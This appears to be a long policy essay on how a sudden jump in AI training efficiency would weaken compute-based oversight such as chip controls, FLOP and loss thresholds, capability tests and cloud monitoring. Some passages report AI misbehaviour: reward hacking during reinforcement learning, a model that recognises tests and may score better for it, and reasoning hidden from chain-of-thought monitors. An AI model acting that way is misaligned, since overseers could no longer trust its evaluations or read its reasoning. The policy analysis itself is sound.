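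Barnett's system is designed to prevent dangerous models from being trained because it would be much harder to stop people from running them. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. The strictest proposed limit for an unmonitored cluster is sixteen H100s, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory and could hold one of these models.

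Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because developers store many copies during an ordinary training run and someone may have taken one. Barnett points out that even a government that had deleted every copy might not be able to prove it to a rival. Other countries would then have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones, which would be far more intrusive than watching for large training runs.

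A sudden gain could therefore do lasting damage even if governments reacted within months. If one developer trained a dangerous model during the delay and released it, a stricter limit on chips wouldn't remove the copies. Barnett is especially concerned about models that can do AI research, since they could discover further gains without a large training run, and restrictions on human researchers wouldn't stop them.

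Chip control would still limit how much anyone could do with a stolen or leaked model. Sixteen H100s running a model with 100 billion active parameters could generate at most about 32,000 tokens a second, enough for several hundred copies at 50 tokens a second each. A data centre with 100,000 chips could run over 6,000 times as many. A few hundred copies might be enough for breaking into computers, but automating a large research programme would take far more. Barnett suggests that some dangerous uses may need so much inference compute that only clusters already under monitoring could provide it.

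### Would limits on chips slow efficiency research?

Researchers need computing power to find better methods, so limits on chips might delay a sudden gain. Most of what AI laboratories spend on computing power goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI. But many past discoveries required surprisingly little computing power.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the FLOP and hardware that the inventors of each used in their published experiments. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could repeat them all in 28 hours.

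Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of FLOP to develop. They do the same mathematics faster or with less memory, so their inventors needed only short tests instead of full training runs. Some of those tests still needed many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then calculated that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the improvements, as would a cap on FLOP equal to GPT-2's training compute. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries either.

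The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the discoveries took more computing power than the published figures suggest. But researchers with fewer chips could have run them longer or stopped unpromising trials sooner. A count of improvements also gives each one equal weight, although two changes produced most of the gains between 2012 and 2023. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed the experiments that introduced the transformer, but it would probably have prevented or long delayed the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data, which researchers found by training hundreds of models at different scales.

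Caps may have more effect in the future. Among improvements that took a measurable amount of computation, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the typical project would use about 1,000 H100s. Some of this growth may have happened because researchers had more chips. But if new methods need larger tests, a cap that would have had little effect in 2017 could block many of them.

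#### Gains that work at small scale

Even if researchers can discover a method with few chips, they may need many more to benefit from it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an improvement "compute-dependent" if its benefit depends on scale and "compute-independent" if it helps at every scale. From published results, they estimate that the transformer, a compute-dependent improvement, cut the computation needed by a factor of 20 to 50 at the scale of its first experiments. The compute-independent improvements each cut it by less than a factor of two.

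They then trained small models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters to test several methods. In the table, a number above 1 means the method needed less computation than the basic model to reach the same loss, and a number below 1 means it needed more.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84× | 1.42× |
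| Rotary position marking | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| These two plus FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model runs | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some earlier ones | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions can't prevent all progress, because some methods help even very small models. The table clearly supports this. The results are weaker evidence of how much progress remains, since developers have used all three successful methods for years. The combined gain also fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so methods in the "independent" group may depend on scale too, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

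Gundlach's estimate from the NanoGPT speedrun is a better guide to the pace of progress under a strict cap. The compute needed for models of the size used there fell about 1.6-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in Ho and colleagues' data, which included much larger models. A thousandfold gain would take about 15 years at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. A cap strict enough to keep researchers at the speedrun's scale might therefore delay such a gain by about eight years, unless they found a new kind of learning that worked well on a few chips.

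Limits on chips also protect better against a method that helps mainly in large runs. With the hypothetical successor to the transformer described earlier, 16 H100s running for six months would gain about 36× in efficiency, while a 10²⁶ FLOP run would gain about 500×. The small cluster would therefore match a run of only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods. Matching today's 10²⁶ FLOP model within 100 days would still take about 320 chips.

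### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Chinese developers have worked under American chip export controls since 2022, and their experience offers some real-world evidence. The best-known example of efficiency under these controls is DeepSeek-V3, which roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B with about an eleventh of the training compute. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

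DeepSeek's result is good evidence that a company with far fewer chips can get close to the frontier. It is weaker evidence that better methods can replace advanced chips, because an H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. The restriction may have encouraged DeepSeek to save computation, but nobody knows what the company would have done without it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

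A more recent report suggests that chips still matter a great deal to an efficient developer. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources on Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the *Kimi Linear* design. They said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if the American rule of November 2026 completely cut off its access to chips in foreign data centres.

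This is a forecast, and Moonshot might want to emphasise the harm to win looser rules. It also concerns a delay, not an end to progress. Still, it fits what DeepSeek's chief executive said and what economics would lead us to expect, since an efficient company gets more from each chip and so loses more by giving one up.

DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore illustrate different effects of export controls. DeepSeek matched a level of capability that other companies had already reached, and better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to do that. Moonshot is trying to keep up with competitors who can use the same methods on many more chips. A sudden tenfold gain would let Moonshot reproduce its current models with a tenth of the hardware, but it wouldn't close the gap with American companies that made the same gain. Export controls can still slow a rival at the frontier long after they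 can no longer stop it from building a particular dangerous model.

### How Plan A depends on monitored chips

AI Futures Project, which also produced the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, has proposed the most detailed plan for chip control between the United States and China. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the two governments adopt an agreement called Plan A, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040.

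*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work without either side trusting the other. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then use sales records and the visible size of data centres to find existing chips, and move them to licensed sites that the other side could inspect. Monitoring equipment at these sites would reveal any prohibited training. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the cost of monitoring at perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

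The planners estimate that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips, and assume that a government might use the other 1.5% for a secret military project. They calculate that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A therefore treats the agreement as a limited time to make AI safe.

If the hidden share were 1.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and those chips were as fast as H100s, the project would have 300,000 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about ten days. The ten-year estimate therefore depends on the much larger amount of research and training needed to go far beyond today's models, rather than on the computing power needed to train one like them.

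A sudden gain would speed up that work. If computation were the only obstacle, the secret project's remaining time would shrink by the same factor as the gain. A tenfold gain five years into a ten-year project would leave six months of work instead of five years. In reality, some experiments have to wait for others, so the time wouldn't fall quite that far. But a hundredfold gain would let 1.5% of the world's chips do as much useful training as 150% of the world's supply could do with the old methods.

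Plan A makes this risk greater in one respect, because it requires companies to publish their AI research. Publication reduces the incentive to race for secret discoveries and lets each government see what the other is doing. To limit the danger, Plan A has companies improve their models mainly through larger training runs, because a hidden project could copy a published method but would still lack the data centre needed for a large run. If someone discovered a much better method, a secret project would get it at the same time as everyone else.

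Anthropic's disclosure that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP led to a dispute over this part of the plan. On 5 December, backslashN argued that publishing better methods is safe only while the clusters able to use them are monitored, and that this condition might soon fail or might already have failed. Another commenter in the thread concluded that the pause couldn't last as long as the planners had assumed, since frontier models apparently take less compute than people had thought and improvements in training may be easier to find.

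Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods introduced later in 2026 were about three times as efficient. If so, reproducing Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more.

That reply is more reassuring about small groups than about governments. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require 29,000 chips for 100 days, which would be very hard for a small group to hide but is less than a tenth of the 300,000 chips in the example. For a secret government project, it matters more whether improvements have become easier to find, because that would shorten the research as well as the final training run. One company's training totals aren't enough to tell whether they have.

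Barnett's system would restrict research instead of publishing it, which could delay a breakthrough and keep it from spreading. But governments would have to monitor researchers as well as chips, and a state might still run a secret programme. If each country's inspectors visited the other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any breakthrough, and either could use it secretly.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes another problem that a long pause could create. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and good enough software for a very rapid burst of AI progress. If the agreement then collapsed, or one participant secretly broke it, the burst would be faster than if the pause had never happened. A sudden gain late in the pause would be more dangerous than the same gain today, because there would be far more hardware to use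 it on. Plan A could reduce this risk by limiting chip production, but then companies would have to get more of their progress from better methods, which are harder to control.

### Chips outside the rules

Governments also have to decide which processors count as AI chips. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to exclude other chips, as American export rules do, because monitoring every computer would be impractical. After a sudden gain in efficiency, some of the excluded chips would be powerful enough for the AI work the agreement was meant to control.

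Nvidia's H20 shows how a useful chip can fall outside the definition in export rules. Nvidia designed it for China to perform about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a score of about 2,400 under the rules, half the 4,800 at which any chip needs a licence. But it reads its memory faster than an H100, which makes it good at running models. IFP warned that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s. At 40% of top speed, that many could also complete six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP simultaneously in 100 days.

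The Commerce Department could respond quickly by lowering the threshold score, but the threshold would eventually cover ordinary products. A processor that performs 99 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores just under 1,600, the lowest level at which the licensing rule described earlier can apply. It does about a tenth as much arithmetic as an H100, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 290,000 of them for 100 days, or 290 after a thousandfold gain. Graphics cards in gaming computers work at similar speeds. They have less memory and slower connections, so a real run would need more of them, but governments would find it very hard to monitor every card.

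New chip designs could cause a similar problem, because the export score measures a chip's speed, not its energy efficiency. EnCharge's analogue card, at about 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second, also scores close to 1,600, but draws only 8.25 watts. Such cards can't yet train large models. If a later version could, a buyer might assemble a large cluster from chips that were individually too slow to need a licence, and the cluster's electricity use wouldn't reveal it. Regulators could close that gap by also counting energy efficiency or the total computing power in an order.

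These chips would still have to come from the few factories that can make advanced processors. Barnett considers the possibility of a new manufacturing method that didn't need enormous factories, which would remove the easiest place to track chips. Such a method appears unlikely soon, because new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature. Governments would have far longer to prepare for it than for a better training method, which developers could use on the chips they already had.

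## Which forms of oversight would survive a sudden gain?

After a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, governments could still supervise the leading developers through rules that don't count FLOP, such as duties on companies that spend heavily on AI research, tests of what their models can do, and evaluators who work inside the companies. A small developer that kept quiet about its work would escape all of these. Only chip control is meant to find such a developer, but the gain would weaken it more than the other measures, because the developer would need a hundredth as many chips.

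To compare the options, suppose that efficiency rises 100-fold within six months. A dangerous capability that took slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP now takes slightly more than 10²⁴, or about $700,000 of computing. Three developers train models with that capability: a leading company that also builds a much stronger model, a start-up that rents its chips and sells its model openly, and a private group that buys about 290 H100s and trains for 100 days without telling anyone.

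| Form of oversight | Does it still work for the leading company? | For the start-up? | For the private group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that falls on a schedule | Mostly | No | No |
| Threshold in effective compute | Yes | If the regulator knows its methods | No |
| Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, set in advance | Yes | Yes | Only if the group reports itself |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Partly | No | No |
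| Capability tests | Yes | Once somebody tests the model | No |
| Duties based on size or spending | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluators inside companies | Yes | No | No |
| Oversight of inference | Yes | If it has many users | Only if it rents or runs many chips |
| Limits on research or publication | Partly | May keep the method from it | May keep the method from it |
| Chip control | Yes | Yes, through its cloud company | Sometimes |

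### Thresholds that change

Lawmakers could make a threshold fall automatically at the expected rate of progress. If they assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, the American threshold would fall to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, still 60 times too high for the capability in the example. If they assumed a tenfold fall each year, it would be about 30 times too high. The gap would not close later if ordinary progress continued at the assumed pace, because the threshold and the compute needed would then fall at the same rate.

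A falling threshold costs little to administer but would cover more developers every year. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argues that even the fixed threshold is too broad. It cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A threshold in effective compute would take the gain into account. If methods became 100 times more efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 10²⁶ without any change to the law. But somebody would have to measure the improvement. Evaluators with access to a company's code could train small models with the old and new methods and compare them, though this would understate a gain that grows with scale. The hypothetical successor to the transformer would be about 500 times more efficient at 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 6 times more efficient in a test at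 10²¹ FLOP. The start-up might not know how its methods compared with those of the reference year, so it couldn't easily tell whether the law applied to it.

Setting a low threshold in advance avoids the measurement problem. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would just cover the start-up, but it would also cover many harmless models before any gain arrived. Governments could reduce that burden by requiring little of developers just above the threshold, such as registering the model and naming a contact, and reserving audits for larger runs or models with worrying test results. The EU already has the beginnings of such a system, with documentation duties for general-purpose models that start at around 10²³ FLOP. With a register, regulators would at least know which developers to contact when a new method appeared.

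A law can also cover models derived from ones it already covers. New York's RAISE Act originally included distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 removed them in favour of California's language. After a sudden gain, the original wording would still cover a developer who trained a model on a covered model's outputs, but not one who used the new method to train a model from scratch.

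Every version of the threshold relies on developers to report honestly. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found that none had an independent technical way to verify the reported figures or check that developers had disclosed every run.

### Limits on pretraining loss

A limit on loss would automatically account for better algorithms, because they lower the loss even when a developer uses few FLOP. Pachocki proposed such limits in the same post that revealed OpenAI's loss data. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first "common limit", based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's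 written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Pachocki doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model from November at 0.732. If log-perplexity fell by 0.156 a year, the rate that Cotra and Denain measured after February, the unreleased model's successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

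Loss has practical advantages over ordinary tests. It measures broad ability in one number, it stays informative even when models get every question right, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR employee speaking personally thought loss was much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Cotra also called loss a natural measure for setting limits.

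In the example, a loss limit would stop the leading company from using the gain to pretrain a model beyond the limit. It would not stop the start-up or the private group, even if both had signed the agreement, because they are reproducing an existing model, and every existing OpenAI model still has a loss above 0.70. A limit designed to slow the frontier therefore doesn't prevent anyone from reproducing earlier models with less computing power.

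#### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan responded for Anthropic with three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* at almost the same loss, largely because of reinforcement learning. The table adds two more OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
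|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A loss limit would also have failed to distinguish between Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test data even though their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

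Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply directly to them, particularly if a limit left reinforcement learning and longer answers as the only ways to improve.

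#### How a company could raise its loss

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. Customers pay for the finished model and don't care about its loss before reinforcement learning. A company could change how it shrinks the updates to the model at the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or switch to text diffusion, which doesn't produce the same kind of loss. With a limit in force, these would be sensible business choices even for a company that didn't intend to cheat.

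*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model could assign zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, and so never write one. A single such token in the test would then make its log-perplexity infinite.

A milder trick would be enough. A developer could make its model assign 10% of its probability to a dummy token that never occurs in real text. Every real token would keep 90% of its former probability and the same rank, so the model would write just as well once the developer switched the dummy token off. The measured log-perplexity would rise by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. A model with a true log-perplexity of 0.66, well past Pachocki's window, would then score 0.765 and look slightly weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra.

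An auditor who could see the model's probabilities would notice that trick at once. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch flagrant cases by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by giving the model a little more training to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure about unusual training goals and tokenisers, where it may be unclear what counts as cheating. Davidmanheim still thinks loss would be harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. Kaplan prefers capability scores, partly because a company can lower them only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

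Loss can also mislead when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Imagine two models answering 100 yes-or-no questions:

- The first gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on 90 questions and 0.1% on the other ten. It is right 90 times, with an average loss of 0.79.
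- The second gives the correct answer 60% on 80 questions and 40% on the other 20. It is right only 80 times, but its average loss is 0.59.

The first model has the higher loss because it is very confident when it is wrong.

#### Would a limit lead to riskier training?

Kaplan's third objection is that companies facing a limit on pretraining would train smaller base models and then do much more reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Heavier reinforcement learning makes mistakes in the rewards more harmful. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing what its users want.

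Anthropic published some evidence that larger base models turn out better behaved. It ran an automated audit of four models that had entered later training together and scored each for misaligned behaviour (lower is better). Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its low score.

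OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but expects monitoring models to improve too. Four scores from one company are too few to tell which danger is greater. The first objection has much stronger support because it rests on large differences in OpenAI's own data.

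#### Comparing one laboratory with another

OpenAI and Anthropic use different test data, so comparing Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 doesn't show which model predicts better. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily make a shared test, although every company would have to keep it out of its training data.

Even on a shared test, the companies' tokenisers would distort the comparison. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose a sample of 400 characters becomes 100 tokens for one model, with a loss of 0.76 each, and 140 tokens for another, with a loss of 0.543 each. Both have a total loss of 76, so they predict the text equally well, but only the second appears to have passed the limit. Dividing by characters corrects this:

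loss per character = loss per token × tokens ÷ characters

Both models then score 0.19. When Davidmanheim complained, several OpenAI researchers replied that such adjustments would be easy and that they had not been making a specific proposal.

Pachocki's post itself lists four difficulties: laboratories are hard to compare, loss is only weakly linked to any particular danger, progress also happens outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go or, therefore, how much improvement remains.

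Larsen and colleagues share Anthropic's concern that companies would save up better algorithms while they waited, and add that other developers could steal those algorithms. They still think a loss limit would be worthwhile as part of a wider system.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test examines the finished model, so it works equally well whether training took 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²⁴. A government might give the model a copy of a hospital network and measure how often the model breaks in. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a legal definition of frontier models. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to serious risks and would come with a process for updating it. Kaplan would combine a general capability score with tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them.

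The definition must be absolute to work after a sudden gain. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Center for Data Innovation praises this for keeping the category small. But in the example, the leading company's next model would be far ahead of the start-up's, so the start-up's model would be ordinary by a relative standard even though it could still break into the hospital.

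A regulator could test the model without the start-up's cooperation, because anyone can buy access to it. But unless the regulator tested every product on the market, it would need a reason to choose that one, which training compute used to provide. Without that signal, the regulator could run a short, cheap set of tests on every new model with more than a certain number of users, then closely examine the few that did best. This would cost more than reading a declared FLOP figure and would happen only after release.

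General scores are also unreliable as a basis for a fixed legal limit. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the Epoch index with IQ. The index's modelling assumptions determine how far apart the points are, so ten points near the top may not represent the same improvement as ten lower down. Scores depend on testing conditions too. On Anthropic's version of the index, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. A limit of 178 would separate the two models, perhaps only because they were tested differently.

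A more serious weakness is that some models can tell when someone is testing them. If the models most aware of testing also behave best in tests, as Fable 5.2 did, a good result becomes less reassuring as models improve. This affects tests of ability less than tests of behaviour, since a model could hide a skill but can't fake one that it lacks.

### Duties attached to companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 to regulate the developer instead of the model. Under entity-based regulation, a company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development takes on duties covering its conduct as a whole, including security and the models it uses only internally. California's revenue test and the FRONTIER Act's spending test partly follow this approach, but both apply only to developers that have already crossed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

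A pure spending test would be the simplest way to keep supervising the leading companies. They would have no reason to spend less after a hundredfold gain, because competitors would use the same gain to build stronger models. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on its pace of research. Kaplan adds that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total spending would therefore remain informative even after the size of its largest run stopped being a useful measure.

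Companies already keep accounts, so the spending test would cost little to apply. It would cover some large firms whose AI work was harmless, and lawyers would argue over which salaries and chips counted as AI research. A company could also avoid the test by dividing its work among subsidiaries, unless the law added their spending together.

However, the test exempts small developers on purpose. The start-up's $700,000 is 0.07% of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include the start-up would impose the duties on thousands of ordinary software companies, most of which will never train a large model.

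### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Someone working inside the leading company could learn of a sudden gain months before it appeared in a product. The best example so far is METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return yet hindered further acceleration. Kaplan wants companies to track how much AI speeds up their research and how much people still take part in it, with embedded evaluators checking the figures. Lorica argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

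The measurements could trigger limits. Amodei has suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company waits some days after training a stronger model before using it for AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would go much further and allow only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Neither rule depends on FLOP, so both would still apply in the example. The leading company would have to wait before using its new model to search for the next gain, though people and older models could continue the search.

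In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the resources for research directly. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Their example company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They suggest capping the 64% share at 15% from January 2027 and moving the freed computing power to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that this would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year.

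A sudden gain would undo much of that delay. With methods 100 times more efficient, 15% of the company's chips could do about 23 times as much training as the original 64% could before. The cap would be more useful before a gain, because it would leave less computing power for the experiments needed to find one. The cap also depends on telling capabilities research from safety research, and Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition. To avoid that problem, Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to spend a minimum share, such as 25%, on work whose code and results they publish.

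Relying on evaluators requires more cooperation from the company than any other option. METR, for example, couldn't publish the estimates of algorithmic progress that it saw at Anthropic. A law could require companies to send the regulator a confidential, unredacted report of a large gain within days. That would solve the problem at companies that have evaluators, but there will never be enough evaluators for every start-up.

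### Oversight of inference

A model can do harm only when someone runs it, so governments could supervise large-scale use as well as training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that laws in several countries assumed capability would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Cloud companies are the most practical place to intervene. Ansari finds that they already hold the records they would need, including each customer's chip-hours, network traffic and power use, and could soon check customers' identities much as banks do.

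A sudden gain in training efficiency would weaken this kind of oversight less than it would weaken a compute threshold. If the developer achieved the hundredfold saving by cutting parameters and training tokens equally, the model would have a tenth of the parameters and take a tenth of the computation to run. Someone who wanted to run a million copies for automated research would still need a large data centre and would be easy to notice.

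Someone who needed only a few copies of a model would not stand out by how much computing power they used. Sixteen H100s could already run several hundred copies of a large model, and after this gain they could run several thousand. A group using those copies to break into computers would look like any small business with a few servers. Inspecting what customers do with their chips more closely would find more misuse, but it would also expose the private work of millions of people and companies to their suppliers.

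### Limits on research or publication

Limits on research might prevent a sudden gain from being discovered, and limits on publication might keep it from spreading. All the other options respond after someone has found it. The treaty that Barnett supports would restrict research into more efficient training. Larsen and colleagues suggest limiting pretraining research alongside pretraining loss, so that unused improvements don't accumulate.

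Secrecy would help most in the first months, while the start-up and the private group tried to find the method independently. But a method can be simple enough to explain in conversation, like the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Classifying such a method as secret might delay its spread by months, but probably not by decades.

Enforcement would be intrusive because many useful discoveries need only a few chips, as Barnett's own study found. Inspectors would have to watch what researchers think about and write. The rules would also hold back work that makes AI cheaper for schools and scientists. Companies would have a legal reason to tell outsiders less, which could leave regulators as unaware of a gain as everyone else.

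### Finding a developer nobody knows about

Most of these options require the regulator to know first which company to audit, whose loss to measure or which model to test. In the example, the private group has no product, no large budget and no reason to report itself. Unless a member talks or somebody traces an attack back to the group, its chips are the main physical evidence.

Ansari's study rates 20 ways of using hardware for oversight, and several could in principle find undeclared training. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in a cooperative cloud data centre, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. It is less accurate when they spread a run across several providers, and it can't monitor chips that the group owns. Electricity use and heat visible from the air can reveal a large private data centre, but after the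 gain the group's cluster draws only 410 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. Power use also doesn't show whether a cluster is running AI, weather simulations or financial models, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often this method would raise a false alarm.

Sales records are more promising, since a seller knows who bought 290 chips. They fail if the group buys from smugglers or in small lots. A regulator that investigated every order of that size would also mostly be investigating universities and hospitals.

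A meter inside each chip would be harder to avoid, because it would count operations wherever the chip went. Chips like the H100 already contain counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be common in five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, ordinary progress alone would by then have cut it at least 300-fold.
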